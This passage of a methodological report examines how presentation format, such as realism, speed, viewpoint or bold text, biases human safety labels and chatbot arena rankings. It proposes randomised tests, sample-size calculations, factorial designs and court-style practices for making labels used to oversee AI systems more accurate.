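Huang and colleagues report that Arena.ai's leaderboard has applied the adjustment by default since May 2025. The French arena Compar:IA does too. On its site in July 2026, the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

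A larger adjustment isn't necessarily better. As one outside test, Zilinskas and colleagues compared model rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many measures of ability. For the 38 models they could match, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the index. The correlation was 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, a difference that chance could explain, and 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language.

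A single correction doesn't fit every task either. One standard deviation more bold text was associated with 64 percent higher odds of winning in conversations about politics, but only 15 percent higher odds in those about education. The 2024 paper introducing *VisionArena*, where people vote on answers about images, reports that the adjustment had a large effect on the rankings for image captions. The size of the correction can also be very uncertain. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, the estimated weight of length was 0.17, with a range from −0.04 to 0.37, so those votes could not establish that length helped.

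Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that separating the effects of style and substance requires an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content fixed. Such an experiment is easier to run with generated scenarios than with chatbot answers, because a physics engine can replay the same near miss repeatedly.

### A randomised test

A labelling project could run the test in five steps.

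1. Fix the events. The developer takes near misses from a physics engine or a robot's logs and saves every position and time. Prompting a video model twice won't do.
2. Render each event in two or more formats. Someone who won't be labelling then checks that distances and timings match across the versions.
3. Assign the formats at random. A computer chooses which version each person sees, and nobody sees the same event twice.
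4. Hide the purpose. Labellers receive their usual instructions and learn about the comparison afterwards. If they knew that the study was about realism, they might try to correct for it, and could overcorrect.
5. Compare the shares of "unsafe" labels. The developer should decide which comparison counts before seeing any data.

People sometimes change their judgments from one day to the next, which complicated the comparison of virtual reality with flat video. Random assignment controls for this inconsistency because it occurs in both groups.

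It also helps to ask a factual question after each label, such as how close the robot came. If people who watch the video guess 30 centimetres and people who read the text guess 80, the formats have given them different beliefs about the distance, which could explain some of the difference in labels. If both groups guess 40 centimetres but label the pass differently, the developer has to look for another cause.

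### How many labels the test needs

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of "unsafe" labels in the two formats. The number of independent labels needed in each format is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For a rise from 40 to 50 percent,

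n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01 ≈ 385.

Labels from the same person are not independent, because some people are stricter than others. If each person gives m labels, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the project has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If each person gives ten labels and the correlation between one person's labels is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The test then needs about 730 labels per format, or 73 people.

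| Rise in "unsafe" labels | Independent labels per format | Labels per format with ten from each person |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 45% | 1,530 | 2,910 |
| 40% to 50% | 385 | 730 |
| 40% to 60% | 95 | 180 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many labels. Detecting the hypothetical 30-point gap in the delivery robot example at the start of the report would take only about 40 independent labels per format.

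The test needs fewer people if each person judges some events in each format. Strict people then raise the "unsafe" rate equally in both formats, so their strictness cancels out when the formats are compared. If that strictness is the only source of the correlation, the multiplier falls from 1.9 to 1 − ρ, or 0.9, and the whole test would need about 70 people instead of about 146. However, people who see both formats may guess the test's purpose, and seeing one format may affect how they judge events in the next.

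The test also needs enough different events. The second study in *Look there!* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2019) compared body-camera footage with a bystander's view. The body camera made the officer look better in only one of four police encounters. A test using a single encounter could have found a bias or none, depending on the encounter.

Suppose a format raises "unsafe" labels by 10 points on average, but the rise varies between events with a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of the estimated average is then

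√(15² / number of events + 3.6²),

where 3.6 points is the error that remains with 385 independent labels per format. With four events the total is 8.3 points, and the chance of detecting the effect drops to about 22 percent. With 40 events it is 4.3 points and the chance is about 64 percent. Doubling the labels as well brings it back to about 80 percent. Extra labels on the same four events would hardly help.

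If a project collects 385 independent labels per format and finds no difference between formats, the result is still compatible with an effect of up to about 7 percentage points in either direction. Narrowing that margin to 2 points would take about 4,700 labels per format, and the added precision may not justify that much labelling.

### Testing realism, speed and viewpoint together

The same test can cover three features at once. The developer makes eight versions of each near miss, one for every combination of realism (plain figures or photorealistic), speed (normal or half) and viewpoint (overhead or the pedestrian's). To find the effect of realism, the developer compares the average rate of "unsafe" labels in the four photorealistic versions with that in the four plain ones. The developer can find the effects of speed and viewpoint by grouping the same labels by those features instead.

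Every label therefore contributes to all three comparisons. The project still needs about 770 independent labels, or about 96 per version, whereas three separate experiments would need 2,310. If each person gives ten labels, the total rises to about 1,460, or 183 per version. Sandberg and colleagues chose their design for the same reason. They planned for at least 288 people to test four interventions in all 16 combinations, whereas comparing four separate groups would have needed 580.

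The saving applies only to the average effect of each feature. If, for example, the project wanted to detect that slow motion has a 10-point larger effect in photorealistic clips than in plain ones, it would need about four times as many labels, or roughly 3,080 independent ones. In the regression used by Sandberg and colleagues, an interaction coefficient represents twice as large a difference as a main-effect coefficient of the same size. Their statement that the design detects interactions as easily as main effects is therefore true of the coefficients but not of the differences they represent.

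Making more comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. Testing three features while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent increases the requirement from 385 to about 513 independent labels at each setting. Sandberg and colleagues' first study tested 15 effects without such an adjustment and found one to be significant. If none of the 15 had been real, the chance of at least one false alarm would still have been 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54 percent, so the researchers were right to run a second study before recommending anything.

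### What to do if the format matters

The easiest response to format effects is to use one format for everything, as New Zealand's police did. This makes labels from different weeks and teams comparable, but the format still shifts every label in the same way, and collecting more labels can't remove that shift.

Varying the format at random prevents a reward model from associating a particular look with a particular kind of behaviour. It costs more, because the developer has to render events in several ways and collect extra labels to average out the added noise. The average is also a compromise between formats, and there is no particular reason to think it is correct. For the delivery robot's swerve, an even mixture of video and text would put the "unsafe" rate at 45 percent.

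A project that has varied its formats at random can also estimate a format term. This uses the labels more efficiently, but it takes statistical work and can correct only for recorded settings. The size of the effect may change with the task, as it did for bold text, so the project would have to keep measuring it. For single labels such as "unsafe", the developer must also choose which format counts as neutral. Comparisons between two clips avoid that choice because only the difference in format enters the formula.

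Showing each person several versions of a scenario gives them more information and may reveal that a judgment depends on the camera. Two versions take roughly twice as long to watch as one. People may give more weight to whichever version they saw last, and the evidence on slow motion suggests that part of the format effect will remain. This method probably makes most sense for a small number of important decisions, such as whether to release a system.

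### Finding out which label is right

These four responses all start from the difference between formats, so none of them identifies the correct label. To find out which format is more accurate, a developer needs events whose correct labels have been established in some other way.

Lassiter and colleagues describe such a case. A court convicted Peter Reilly of killing his mother, largely because he confessed, but evidence found two years later showed that he could not have done it. Mock jurors who saw his interrogation with the camera on the interrogator were less likely to think him guilty, and so more accurate, than those who saw either of the other views.

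Lassiter and colleagues were cautious about generalizing from this, because a way of filming that makes people doubt confessions will look accurate whenever the suspect is innocent and might mislead them when the suspect is guilty. A labelling project that tests its formats only on dangerous events could easily mistake a tendency to call events unsafe for accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who watch a video call 90 percent of dangerous events and 50 percent of harmless ones unsafe, while people who read a text call 70 percent of dangerous events and 20 percent of harmless ones unsafe. The video viewers are more accurate on dangerous events, but on an even mixture of the two, the text readers are right 75 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8) and the video viewers 70 percent (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5).

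Even then, the developer may reasonably prefer the video if missing a danger is far worse than stopping a harmless robot.

Physical questions, such as whether the robot touched someone or could have stopped in time, have answers that can be checked independently of the labels. To check "unsafe" in the same way, the developer first has to define the word, for example as passing within 50 centimetres of a person at more than walking pace. Once the definition is that exact, a program can apply it to the log, and people are needed mainly for cases the definition doesn't cover.

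### Court standards as labelling practices

Most of the standards that courts adopted have a rough equivalent in labelling, though some fit better than others. Nobody has tested whether these practices improve labels.

| Court standard | Labelling practice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that the method is valid | Check the simulator against real trials on whatever people will judge, such as stopping distance | A simulator may be accurate on familiar events and wrong on rare ones |
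| Match the testimony or data | Compare each clip with its event log, and mark details that the generator invented | A clip made from a short prompt has no log |
| Weigh usefulness against unfair prejudice | Drop features that move labels in a randomised test without making them more accurate | The test needs events with known answers |
| Leave out sound, expressions and injury | Omit emotional detail that the question doesn't require | A plain picture can still sway people, and some questions are about distress |
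| Refuse a first-person view that no witness can support | Use a pedestrian's view only if the log fixes where she was and which way she faced | The view still leaves out what she noticed or felt |
| Show the exhibit to the other side before trial | Have people outside the team inspect the clips before labelling starts | They may have no reason to look hard for faults |
| Tell jurors whose version they are watching | State before the clip what is recorded, calculated or invented, and why that matters | Instructions remove only part of an effect |
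| Keep illustrative aids out of the jury room | Ask for the label after the clip has ended, with the logged facts still on screen | People may need to replay the clip to check a detail |
| Put the aid in the court record | Store the prompt, model version, camera position, speed and random seed with every label | Storing them helps only if someone analyses them |
| Consider whether the other side can afford a reply | Show an alternative version that fits the same log | Somebody has to decide which alternative is fair |

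Recording the settings probably brings the most benefit for the effort. It adds almost no work per label, and it lets a developer revisit old labels after discovering a format effect. If a developer learns in a project's second year that low cameras raise "unsafe" labels, they can find and relabel the clips that used them. Without the settings, they might have to start the labelling again.

The rule about the jury room applies least well to labelling, because replaying a clip can help an overseer notice that a gripper never touched the ball. A project could test labelling with and without replays instead of copying the court's rule.

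Several of the weaknesses in the table arise because no one in a labelling project represents the pedestrian or the delivery robot as a lawyer would in a trial. Trial standards depend on a lawyer who wants the exhibit to fail. That lawyer looks for a wrong braking rate, finds an expert to question a figure's posture, and objects if the judge forgets an instruction. A developer can invite objections to a clip, but the people who made it usually want to finish the batch rather than look for faults.

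A project could appoint two opponents, each a person or an AI model, one to try to show that a clip makes the behaviour look more dangerous than the log supports and the other to argue that it looks too safe. Doing this for every clip would be slow, but a random 5 percent of 10,000 clips is a manageable 500. The developer could pay for each error that the opponents prove from the log, since they may not look very hard without an incentive.

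This would still be weaker than a trial. Opponents who work for the same developer may share its assumptions, and an AI opponent may share the blind spots of the model that generated the clip. Opponents can prove that a robot passed at 40 centimetres when the video shows 20. If the video includes an invented flinch, they can prove only that it isn't in the log. The developer then has to decide whether to remove the flinch, mark it as invented or show the pass with and without it.
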